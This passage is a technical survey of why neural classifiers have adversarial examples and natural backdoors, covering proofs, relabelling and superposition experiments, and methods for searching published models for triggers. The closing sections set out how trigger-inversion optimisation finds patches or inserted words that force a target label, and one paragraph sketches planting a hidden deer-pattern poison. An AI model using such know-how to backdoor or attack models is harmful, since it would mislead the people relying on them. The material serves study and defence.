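The small example has more training data than this allows, so it is only an illustration. Vardi and colleagues first prove that if no inner product exceeds d/2, a robust network exists for such data. It labels every example correctly, and no change shorter than √d/8 flips any of these labels. They then prove that if each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data, then in every network that gradient flow can converge to, a change no larger than a constant times √(d/m) flips the label of every training example. When m is proportional to d, the size of this change stays constant while the inputs grow as √d.

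The change is always a multiple of one vector,

z = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ,

which adds up the positive examples and subtracts the negative ones. Subtracting z flips the positive examples, and adding z flips the negative ones. One vector works for all of them because the optimality conditions make each neuron's weights a combination of training examples. Neurons that push the output up have weights that point towards positive examples and away from negative ones, and neurons that push it down have the reverse. When the examples are nearly perpendicular, these contributions hardly interfere with one another. Subtracting z therefore never raises the input to an "up" neuron and never lowers the input to a "down" neuron, whatever the starting input was.

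An attacker who wants the label -1 can thus subtract the same z every time. That makes z a trigger and the network's response to it a natural backdoor, although z is spread over the whole input rather than confined to a patch. The vector depends only on the training data, so it works on every network with one hidden layer that gradient flow could produce from that data. Vardi and colleagues connect this to the observation that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

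The theorem holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, but its assumptions about the data are much more restrictive. If d is 10,000 and the examples lie at random on a sphere, two of them typically have an inner product of around 100, so the formula allows only about a dozen training examples. The theorem also assumes that training continues forever, and it covers changes to the training examples, not to new inputs. An extension allows a training set of any size if the examples on the margin, which are those with the smallest outputs, satisfy the same conditions.

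Experiments suggest that the limit on the number of examples comes from the proof, not the networks. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with d input values, for d up to 1,000, using as many as d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 for the largest d). A change much shorter than √d along a single direction still flipped the classification of every example on the margin, and at least 92% of the examples were on the margin. Varying the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them. The results therefore provide little evidence about networks that have learned a pattern that holds for new inputs.

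### Where the bias helps and where it hurts

Photographs of the same kind of object resemble one another, so they form clusters and are not nearly perpendicular. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extended the result to data whose clusters have little correlation with one another. The trained network classifies new inputs accurately, but small changes to those inputs cause errors, even though a much more robust network of the same type exists. This result is closer to practice, where a fragile classifier usually has high test accuracy.

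*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness of networks trained on clustered data to what individual neurons learn. Suppose the class "pet" contains a cluster of cats and a cluster of dogs. Gradient descent tends to make each neuron learn an average of the two cluster centres, even though the network could use separate neurons to detect cats and dogs. Changing an input in the direction opposite to that average then weakens the evidence for both cats and dogs. Li and colleagues proved this for their model and found the same averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They suggest that more detailed labels can make the network more robust.

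Whether gradient descent favours fragile networks also depends on the type of neuron, even on the same kind of data. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version and proved that, on clustered data, neurons then tend to learn individual cluster centres. The resulting network withstands much larger changes to its input.

Even when gradient descent is biased towards a robust boundary, it may take too long to get there. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with two neurons and two training examples, at -1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the boundary's distance from 0 after t steps is proportional to 1/ln(t). Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the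 number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again takes a trillion.

Slow convergence is also a reason for caution about theorems in which the bias is harmful, because they too describe the limit of training. To get close to that limit, Vardi and colleagues kept increasing the step size until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. Ordinary training stops much earlier, and the network it produces may be more or less robust than the one in the limit.

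### Directions that the data never use

Random starting weights can also remain after training and make a network vulnerable. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with the value 0, in every training image. The gradient for a hidden neuron's weight on that pixel is a multiple of the pixel's value, so it is always zero and the weight never changes. The weight has no effect on ordinary images, but an attacker can give it one by brightening the pixel.

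Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a general version in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They assume that the training data lie in a flat subspace, which leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused. An unused direction can involve more than one pixel, such as the difference between two pixels that always have equal values. Every update to a neuron's weights is a combination of training inputs, so training changes only the part of the weights that lies in the subspace.

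An invented example shows how small leftover weights add up. The images have 10,000 pixels, of which 5,000 are always 0 and the rest are about 1 or -1, so a typical image has length 71. Standard initialization draws each weight at random with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, so 0.01 here. If half the neurons are active and the output weights have their usual size, the output's sensitivity to the unused pixels, measured by the length of its gradient, is about 0.5. If an image has an output of 1, changing its unused pixels by a length of 2 can bring the output down to 0, and a slightly larger change flips the label. A change of length 2 is under 3% of the image's length, or about 0.03 per unused pixel.

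This estimate assumes that the same neurons stay active during the change, which may be false. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove the result for a slightly different direction, which combines the leftover starting weights of all the neurons, active or not. The sign of the change depends on which label the attacker wants to change, and its length depends on the input, but the direction is otherwise the same for every input in the subspace, so it is also a trigger. Unlike the vector z in the earlier theorem, it comes from the random starting weights, so two networks trained on the same images from different random starts would have unrelated triggers of this kind.

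The proof covers networks with one hidden layer in which only that layer trains. It also requires many more unused directions than neurons, with ℓ at least 32(m - 1)·log(m²d), where m is now the number of neurons. With the numbers above, that allows at most 12 neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this limit to their proof technique.

A more serious doubt is whether real images leave any direction completely unused. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variation, so the images lie close to a much smaller subspace. But training still adjusts the weights that respond to the other 5%. It is an open problem whether a similar theorem holds for data on a curved surface.

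The theory does fit one puzzling result from the work on image size. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits, ordinary training produced more vulnerable classifiers, but adversarial training did not. Doubling the width and height of a digit gives it 3,136 pixels, but each original pixel becomes a block of four identical ones, so the data still occupy at most 784 dimensions and leave the other 2,352 unused. Adversarial training would train the weights in those unused directions, because adversarial examples do not keep the pixels in a block equal. Leftover starting weights are therefore a plausible explanation for the extra vulnerability, although the classifiers in that experiment were not the simple networks of the proof.

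Melamed and colleagues give two remedies, which are starting from smaller random weights and adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. The penalty, called weight decay, shrinks the unused part of the weights a little at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.0005, for example, less than 1% of the unused part remains after 100,000 steps. In an experiment on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made a three-layer network harder to attack in the unused directions but had almost no effect on attacks within the data's subspace. Developers already use weight decay routinely, and their classifiers still have adversarial examples, so leftover weights can explain only part of the problem.

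### Networks with random weights

Other theorists have studied networks before any training. The simplest case is a linear classifier whose d weights are random with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For an input of length √d, the output is typically around 1 or -1. The weight vector has a length of about 1, so moving the input a distance of roughly 1 along or against it flips the label. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this change is about 0.25% of the input's length.

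Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that the same holds for random ReLU networks with several layers if each layer is narrower than the one before it. Later papers relaxed that condition, and Montanari and Wu removed it in 2022. These results were for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers are more often convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

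*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to random convolutional ReLU networks of any width and any fixed depth. The proof applies concentration of measure to rotations of the input and shows that a nearby input with the opposite label exists, but not how to find it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) supplied a method. It proved that, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step of constant length flips the label. For a typical input, the step is about 1/√d times the input's length, where d is again the total number of input values. This is essentially the smallest change that could work.

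Their argument uses three bounds. The output of a random network is probably no larger than some constant a. Its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the input moves, probably has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient probably changes by no more than C/3. An attacker who keeps moving against the gradient for that distance therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to take it from a to below zero. The proof that a single straight step also works is more technical and requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much, and a smooth activation in place of the ReLU.

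Neither paper's proofs quite cover ordinary image classifiers, even untrained ones. For both ReLU and smooth activations, the proofs require the number of channels (values at each position) to grow at least slowly with the size of the image, but a colour photograph has three channels whatever its size. Daniely also has a theorem without this requirement, for activations such as sigmoids, but with three channels its bound is larger than the image itself.

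Proofs about random weights show that gradient descent usually starts from a fragile network. The ordinary loss does not reward distance from the boundary, so it does not directly push training to remove this fragility. However, these proofs cannot show that the fragility survives training, which may change the weights completely. A random network's labels are also meaningless, so it has no accuracy to lose.

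In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) closed part of this gap. In lazy training, the network has so many neurons that it can fit the data while each weight barely moves from its starting value. They proved that such networks can label new inputs well and still be fooled when an input is changed by a single gradient step. Networks in use generally move much further from their starting weights, so the result is only suggestive for them. Melamed and colleagues' theorem links the two cases differently, because it requires only the weights in unused directions to stay random.

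### How many examples robustness takes

Changing the loss to reward robustness, as adversarial training does, may not be enough to make a classifier robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a training set can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one, whatever the training method.

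Their main model has two classes, each a normal distribution in d dimensions. The centre of class +1 is a vector θ of length √d, and the centre of class -1 is -θ. Every value has random noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker may change each value by up to ε. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 10,000, every value of θ is 1 or -1, and σ is 5. The noise in any single value is then five times the signal.

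One training example is enough to build an accurate classifier, using the example multiplied by its label as the weights. On a new input from class +1, the signal contributes about 10,000 to the score. The noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the new input, so the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 products, leaving a spread of about 2,600 in the score. The score is therefore almost always positive, and the error rate is below 0.1%.

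An attacker can stop the noise in the weights from cancelling by moving each input value by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Those absolute values average about 4.1, mostly because of noise, so with ε = 0.25 the score falls by about 10,200 and the classifier gets roughly half of all inputs wrong. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in the weights, so the same attack lowers the score by only 5,400 and the error rate under attack drops below 0.1%.

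The number of examples needed for a robust classifier grows with the dimension. If σ is proportional to d^(1/4), as in the theorem, and the constant of proportionality is small enough, one example still suffices for 1% ordinary error. Averaging gives a robust classifier with a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, so for the same ε, a hundred times as many dimensions require ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any algorithm has an expected error rate of almost 50% under attack, about the same as always giving the same label.

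The lower bound holds because a small training set leaves θ uncertain. The attacker takes the best estimate of θ from the training examples, subtracts it from inputs in class +1, and adds it to inputs in class -1. If every value in the estimate is small enough for the attacker to do this, both classes look the same to anyone who knows only the training data. One change per class defeats every learning algorithm, so here too a single trigger works on many inputs and models. A robust classifier does exist, since using the exact θ as the weights would withstand any ε well below 1. The obstacle is lack of data, whereas the earlier theorems about evenly spread inputs hold however much data there is.

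The result depends heavily on the distribution. In a second model, every input value is either 1 or -1, and a single example again gives an accurate classifier. Linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to 1 or -1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is then enough. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to be robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours vary continuously.

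Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the network resisted attacks on essentially all its training images but labelled only 47% of test images correctly under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack. A shortage of data would produce this gap, but so could other kinds of overfitting. There was more direct evidence of a data shortage on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers. As the training set grew, accuracy without an attack levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

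## Experiments on what causes the weakness

Proofs about simple networks do not establish why the networks in everyday use are so easy to fool. To find the cause, experimenters have changed the training data or the network and checked whether the weakness changed too.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that accurate image classifiers mislabelled pictures after changes too small for people to notice. The networks were trained normally, so the weakness was accidental. Other networks often mislabelled the same altered pictures, even when they had a different design or were trained on a different sample of data.

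In 2015, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. When an attacker shifts every input value of a linear classifier against the sign of its weight, many tiny effects add up, as in Schmidt and colleagues' model.

Linearity is an incomplete explanation. In a linear classifier, the best direction of attack is the same everywhere, so one large step works as well as many small ones. Against real networks, attacks that take many small steps and recompute the direction each time work much better than a single large step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) takes this as a sign that curvature matters even over short distances. Linearity also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns.

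### Training on wrong labels

Classifiers may rely on faint patterns because those patterns help predict the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and -1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful.

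An invented example with two values per image shows why training might favour such a feature. In class +1 the first value averages 3 and the second averages 0.1, and in class -1 the averages are -3 and -0.1. The standard deviation is 3 for the first value and 0.03 for the second. A classifier that uses only the first value is right 84% of the time. The most accurate classifier relies almost entirely on the second value and is right 99.97% of the time. If an attacker can move each image by a distance of 0.2, accuracy falls to 82% for the first classifier and below 1% for the second.

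To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They picked a target class for every training image. In a random-label version they drew the target at random. In a fixed-label version it depended on the true class, so that, for example, every cat got the target "deer".
3. They altered each image slightly until the network assigned it to the target class.
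4. They relabelled the image as the target class. A person would still see a cat, and would think the label was a mistake.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images alone, then tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
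|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label version | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-label version | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-label result is more surprising, because a network that had learned what people see in those pictures would call every cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network must have learned to recognise deer from the faint changes that step 3 made to pictures of cats. Since it then recognised real deer, ordinary photographs of deer must contain similar patterns. The changes to the CIFAR-10 pictures had a length of at most 0.5, compared with about 28 for a plain mid-grey image.

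On this view, a classifier with adversarial examples may have learned correctly from its training data. It found patterns that predict the label, and an attacker can overwrite those patterns without changing anything a person would notice. A classifier retrained on the same clean data would learn them again. The view also explains why adversarial examples fool several networks at once, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-label images, and the kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. The same reasoning would apply to a trigger that works on several models.

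In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took a second image at random and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the first image. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance.

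### Objections to the features explanation

The random-label result could come partly from robust features. Suppose a robust feature has the value 1 for cats and -1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the images labelled "cat" include equal numbers of cats at 1.1 and dogs at -0.9, which average 0.1. Those labelled "dog" average -0.1. A network could learn the visible difference between cats and dogs from this gap, without using hidden patterns. Goh (2019) tested for this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-label images, so some of the network's success may well come from ordinary visible features. From the fixed-label images it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-label version is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features,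 even though its accuracy is lower.

A different objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made such examples for CIFAR-10 using ten extra networks trained on the same data from different random starts. He altered each image so that the target network mislabeled it but the ten others still labeled it correctly. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment with these images. The table compares them with standard adversarial examples, under a limit on the change to each pixel value (8/255) and under a limit on the length of the whole change (2.5).

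| Limit and attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the relabelled ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel value, standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Per pixel value, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Whole change, standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Whole change, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's examples almost always fooled the target network but rarely fooled a new one. A network trained on them learned to match what the pictures visibly showed to the wrong labels, as a person would have. With the per-pixel limit, it gave 75.9% of test images the shifted label, for example labelling cats as deer, as in its training set.

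Melamed and colleagues' proof describes one way a network can develop weaknesses that other networks don't share, through random starting weights that training never changes. Nakkiran's results fit this explanation, but he did not test whether unchanged weights were the cause.

Nakkiran also built a data set with no non-robust features. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as -1 and white as +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel value. He trained ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. To fit a white image labelled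 "black", a network has to change its answer abruptly within a region full of other white images, and Nakkiran suggests that this makes it fragile. Wrong labels can thus cause an accidental vulnerability even when nobody has tampered with the data and no faint pattern predicts the label.

The original team accepted these results. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) wrote that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data set is the only cause. They had claimed that fixing errors such as overfitting would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because the useful features would remain. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples fit the earlier pattern, since the examples from which a new network learns nothing also fail to fool it.

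In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the patterns are generally useful. They used the companion procedure to build images that contained only the features of an ordinary classifier, then trained networks on them with three objectives that do not involve labels: matching two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise. In each case they trained a linear classifier on top and compared its accuracy with what the same objective achieved on natural images. With the worst objective for each kind of feature, the non-robust features on CIFAR-10 kept 30.7% of that accuracy, while the features of an adversarially trained network kept 79.1%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different designs of network trained on labels, but poorly between training objectives, even when the design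 was the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts, tied to one way of training, than real properties of objects. Some of the drop is unsurprising, though, because the images in this test look like one thing but are labeled as another. A network that never sees the labels during its main training will mostly learn the visible content, since that training does little to make it record a faint pattern that matters only for the label. It makes little difference to an attacker whether such a pattern would help to fill in missing pixels. Most classifiers learn from labels, and the finding that they use patterns people cannot see still stands.

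The companion experiment holds up less well. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on classifiers trained on the supposedly robust images. When the length of the change was limited to 0.5, the better of two versions labelled only 19% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A classifier that gives every image the same label would get 10%. Engstrom and colleagues had cited these images as proof that ordinary training can produce robust networks if the data are right, but that proof now looks weak. Nakkiran's black and white images independently support the claim that ordinary training can produce robust networks, because training on them makes networks fragile only if the networks also fit wrong labels.

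An attacker could adapt the relabelling experiment to plant a weakness deliberately, using the same patterns that cause accidental ones. Suppose an attacker adds a faint deer pattern to every training picture of a cat and leaves the label "cat" in place. A network trained on those pictures may learn that the deer pattern means "cat", and then call real deer cats. Nakkiran showed, by renaming the classes in the published result, that an attacker could make a CIFAR-10 classifier give such shifted labels 43.7% of the time. Every training label would be correct, and the alterations would not be visible.

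### Features that share dimensions

According to the *superposition* hypothesis, the cause lies inside the network. Researchers who study how networks work often assume that a layer represents each feature, such as the presence of fur, as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

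Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, fur, wheels and wings, as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The network reads each feature by projecting the layer's state onto that feature's arrow. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other features and represents *interference*. Here vⱼ·vᵢ is -0.5 for every pair. A picture that has only fur, at strength 1, gives readings of 1 for fur and -0.5 for wheels and wings. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers the right answer. This works well as long as features seldom occur together.

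An attacker can make them occur together. Adding wheels and wings at strength 0.4 each lowers the fur reading to 1 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.6. The wheel and wing readings are both -0.3, which the ReLU still turns into zero. The network's output therefore shows weaker fur but no sign of the wheels and wings that weakened it. If the three arrows were perpendicular, the fur reading would stay at 1.

The effect grows as more features share each dimension. If the arrows for n features have length 1 and are spread evenly over m dimensions, the most effective change of length e to the feature strengths moves a reading by e·√(n/m), compared with e without superposition. The factor √(n/m) is 1.22 for three features in two dimensions, 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions, and 10 for 100 features per dimension.

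Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples, and found in small models that the two increased together. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. They trained 30 versions and varied how often each feature was present, because a model packs in more features when they are rare. They then measured how much an attack damaged the reconstruction when it could change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length. Models with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the model arranged its features in opposite pairs.

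Gorton and Lewis also tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. In the toy models, it lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. However, the robust models often resisted attack better than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis think the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

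For a real image classifier, they tested only whether changing robustness changes superposition, not the reverse, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition in ResNet18. They compared versions that had gone through adversarial training of different strengths. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active units, each ideally standing for one feature. At the same number of active units, the reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust classifiers, which suggests that those classifiers had less superposition. Adversarial examples also activated more units than ordinary images. In the last stage of the ordinary network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active units from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

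Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of another change in the classifiers that would make them easier to reconstruct. But the features explanation predicts the same result, because if adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns, the network has fewer features to store and so less superposition, even if the faint patterns were the real source of the weakness. The link also may not be general. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measured the number of features differently and found that adversarial training reduced it when the task was hard for the size of the network, but could increase it when the task was easy.

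Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition by forcing a network's information through a narrow layer. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they could check that an attack had not changed the right answer. They derived that the best way to push an input from class j to class k is to change each input value in proportion to how far its direction in the narrow layer lines up with wₖ - wⱼ, the difference between the directions for the two classes. A standard attack's changes had a cosine similarity of between 0.92 and 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0. This agreement is weak evidence for the explanation because the network in the task is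 linear, and following the gradient of a linear network leads almost inevitably to the predicted changes.

Their results on transfer are more informative. As the feature directions of two networks became more alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. They also put narrow layers into image classifiers trained on photographs, and report that successful attacks on these classifiers had the structure their theory predicts. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

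### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues started from the inputs instead of the network's internal features. For each class, they considered the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's *perceptual manifold*. If the set for "cat" spreads through nearly all of image space, then any picture of a dog is close to an image the network confidently classifies as a cat.

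They sampled the set by starting with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the network's confidence in the class, stopping once the confidence passed 90%. From many such samples they calculated the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance of the samples along one of the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. They also estimated dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, a method that gives only a lower bound here.

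For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy and no resistance to attack, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. The figures for CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, were similarly high, and no lower for a caption of random letters than for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

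They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack. The most resistant networks had the lowest-dimensional sets, although even these had a participation ratio of around 250. A random image was also further from these sets. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. They found the same relationships among ImageNet models.

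The samples also changed. In a network that labelled 43% of images correctly under attack, the ratios for individual classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and every sample looked like noise. In a network that labelled 71% correctly, the ratios for deer, dogs and horses were between 80 and 140, and people could recognise the animals in some of the samples.

It is less clear that high dimension causes the weakness. A fragile network confidently calls a noise image a cat after only a tiny adjustment, so the samples remain almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the ordinary network's. The participation ratio therefore partly measures how easy the network is to fool, so we should expect the two to be correlated whatever the cause.

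The comparison with people is also uneven, because photographs of cats are only a small part of what people would accept as a picture of a cat. They would also accept drawings and photographs with a lot of noise. The set of all such images would have a higher dimension than 10 or 20, but it would presumably still exclude the static that networks label "cat" with confidence. The mismatch is therefore real, though its size is uncertain.

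### Telling the explanations apart

Non-robust features and superposition can each produce adversarial examples without the other. The invented images with two values have only two features, so a network with two dimensions does not need superposition, yet the most accurate classifier is still fragile. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, every input value is reliable evidence for its class, but a network with too few dimensions is still easy to fool. Neither mechanism seems necessary to explain the result with black and white images, unless each wrong label that the network memorises counts as a feature. The disagreement is therefore about how much each mechanism contributes in real classifiers.

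Adversarial training is a poor way to test which of the three explanations is correct, because all three predict that a network that becomes robust will use fewer faint patterns, have less interference and assign less of image space to each class. Finding any of these changes in an adversarially trained network does not show which of them made it robust.

The relabelling experiment also leaves the cause unsettled. It shows that the changes in adversarial examples help a new network recognise ordinary images, as the features explanation predicts. But Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition predicts this too, because an attack that works through interference activates a mixture of features that are useful in themselves. A new network that arranges its features similarly could learn from that mixture.

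The two explanations differ more clearly about the effect of changing the network's size while keeping the data the same. If superposition is the main cause, adding dimensions should make a network more robust, provided it doesn't use them to store more features. If faint patterns in the data are the main cause, extra dimensions should make little difference. Vardi and colleagues found almost no difference between networks with 100 and 8,000 neurons, which counts somewhat against superposition, but their networks had one hidden layer and were memorising random labels. A better test would be to reduce interference in a photograph classifier without adversarial training, confirm that it still used the same features, and then attack it.

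The opposite test would remove the faint patterns from the photographs without changing the network. Ilyas and colleagues attempted this with their companion data set, but the networks trained on it scored low under AutoAttack. The procedure may have left some non-robust features in the images, or the networks may have had another source of weakness that cleaning the data could not remove.

High dimension could result from either mechanism, since a network that responds to faint patterns or suffers from interference would classify a lot of noise as cats. To show that high dimension is itself a cause, someone would have to train networks to shrink these sets directly, without using adversarial examples, and find that the networks became robust. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.

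## Searches for triggers in published models

Many developers download a trained classifier instead of training their own, and an attacker can download the same one and search it for triggers. Researchers have run such searches to find out how common natural backdoors are. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 54 image and text classifiers, and *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers models that process program code. Both papers report that natural backdoors are widespread, but the share of inputs on which the triggers work ranges from 1% to 100%.

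### How to search for a trigger

The researcher first picks a target label t, a form of trigger (such as a patch or an inserted word), and a maximum trigger size. A *universal* trigger should make the model classify inputs of every class as t. A *label-specific* trigger only has to work on inputs from one chosen class.

The simplest case is a patch on an image, which Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, an earlier version of the same study, describe with two arrays. The pattern δ holds the trigger's colours. The mask m holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. The altered image is

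x′ = (1 - m)·x + m·δ,

calculated pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and where m is 1 only the pattern shows. Where m is 0.25, a pixel with the value 100 under a pattern value of 200 becomes 125.

The search then looks for the m and δ that minimise

average of ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ·Σm.

The loss ℓ is the training loss computed with the target label t in place of the true label, so it is small when the classifier confidently labels the altered image t. The search averages this loss over a small set of ordinary images, so the same patch has to work on all of them. With a single image, the search would only produce an ordinary adversarial example. The sum Σm measures the size of the trigger, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Without this second term, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of the target class.

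The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it adjusts the trigger and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 program for detecting injected backdoors, works this way. Researchers call the method trigger inversion because it was first used to reconstruct triggers that attackers had planted.

Tao and colleagues replaced the size term with k·(size/β)^b, where β is the largest size allowed and b is greater than 1. This term penalizes small triggers very little and oversized ones heavily. If k is 1 and b is 10, for instance, a trigger at half the limit adds 0.001 to the loss, while one that exceeds the limit by 20% adds 6.2.

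The last step is to measure the attack success rate on images that the search did not use. A trigger for 32-by-32-pixel colour images has 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values, and Tao and colleagues usually fitted them to only 100 images, so a search could find a pattern that works on those images and few others.

Searching for triggers in text requires an extra step, because a word cannot change gradually into another word. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, so the search can start with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent and pushes them towards a single word for each position in the trigger.

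### Two forerunners

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found triggers in ordinary image classifiers in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). They computed a single pattern that changed each pixel value only slightly but made a network mislabel most photographs they added it to. Any wrong label counted as a success.

Tao and colleagues regard these perturbations as related to natural backdoors, but say that natural backdoors have a target label and can take many more forms. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply, arguing that a natural trigger comes from a feature of the training data, whereas a universal perturbation is an artificial product of optimisation. But they find their own triggers by optimisation too, so finding a trigger this way does not show that it is artificial. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, a universal perturbation comes entirely from the training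 data.

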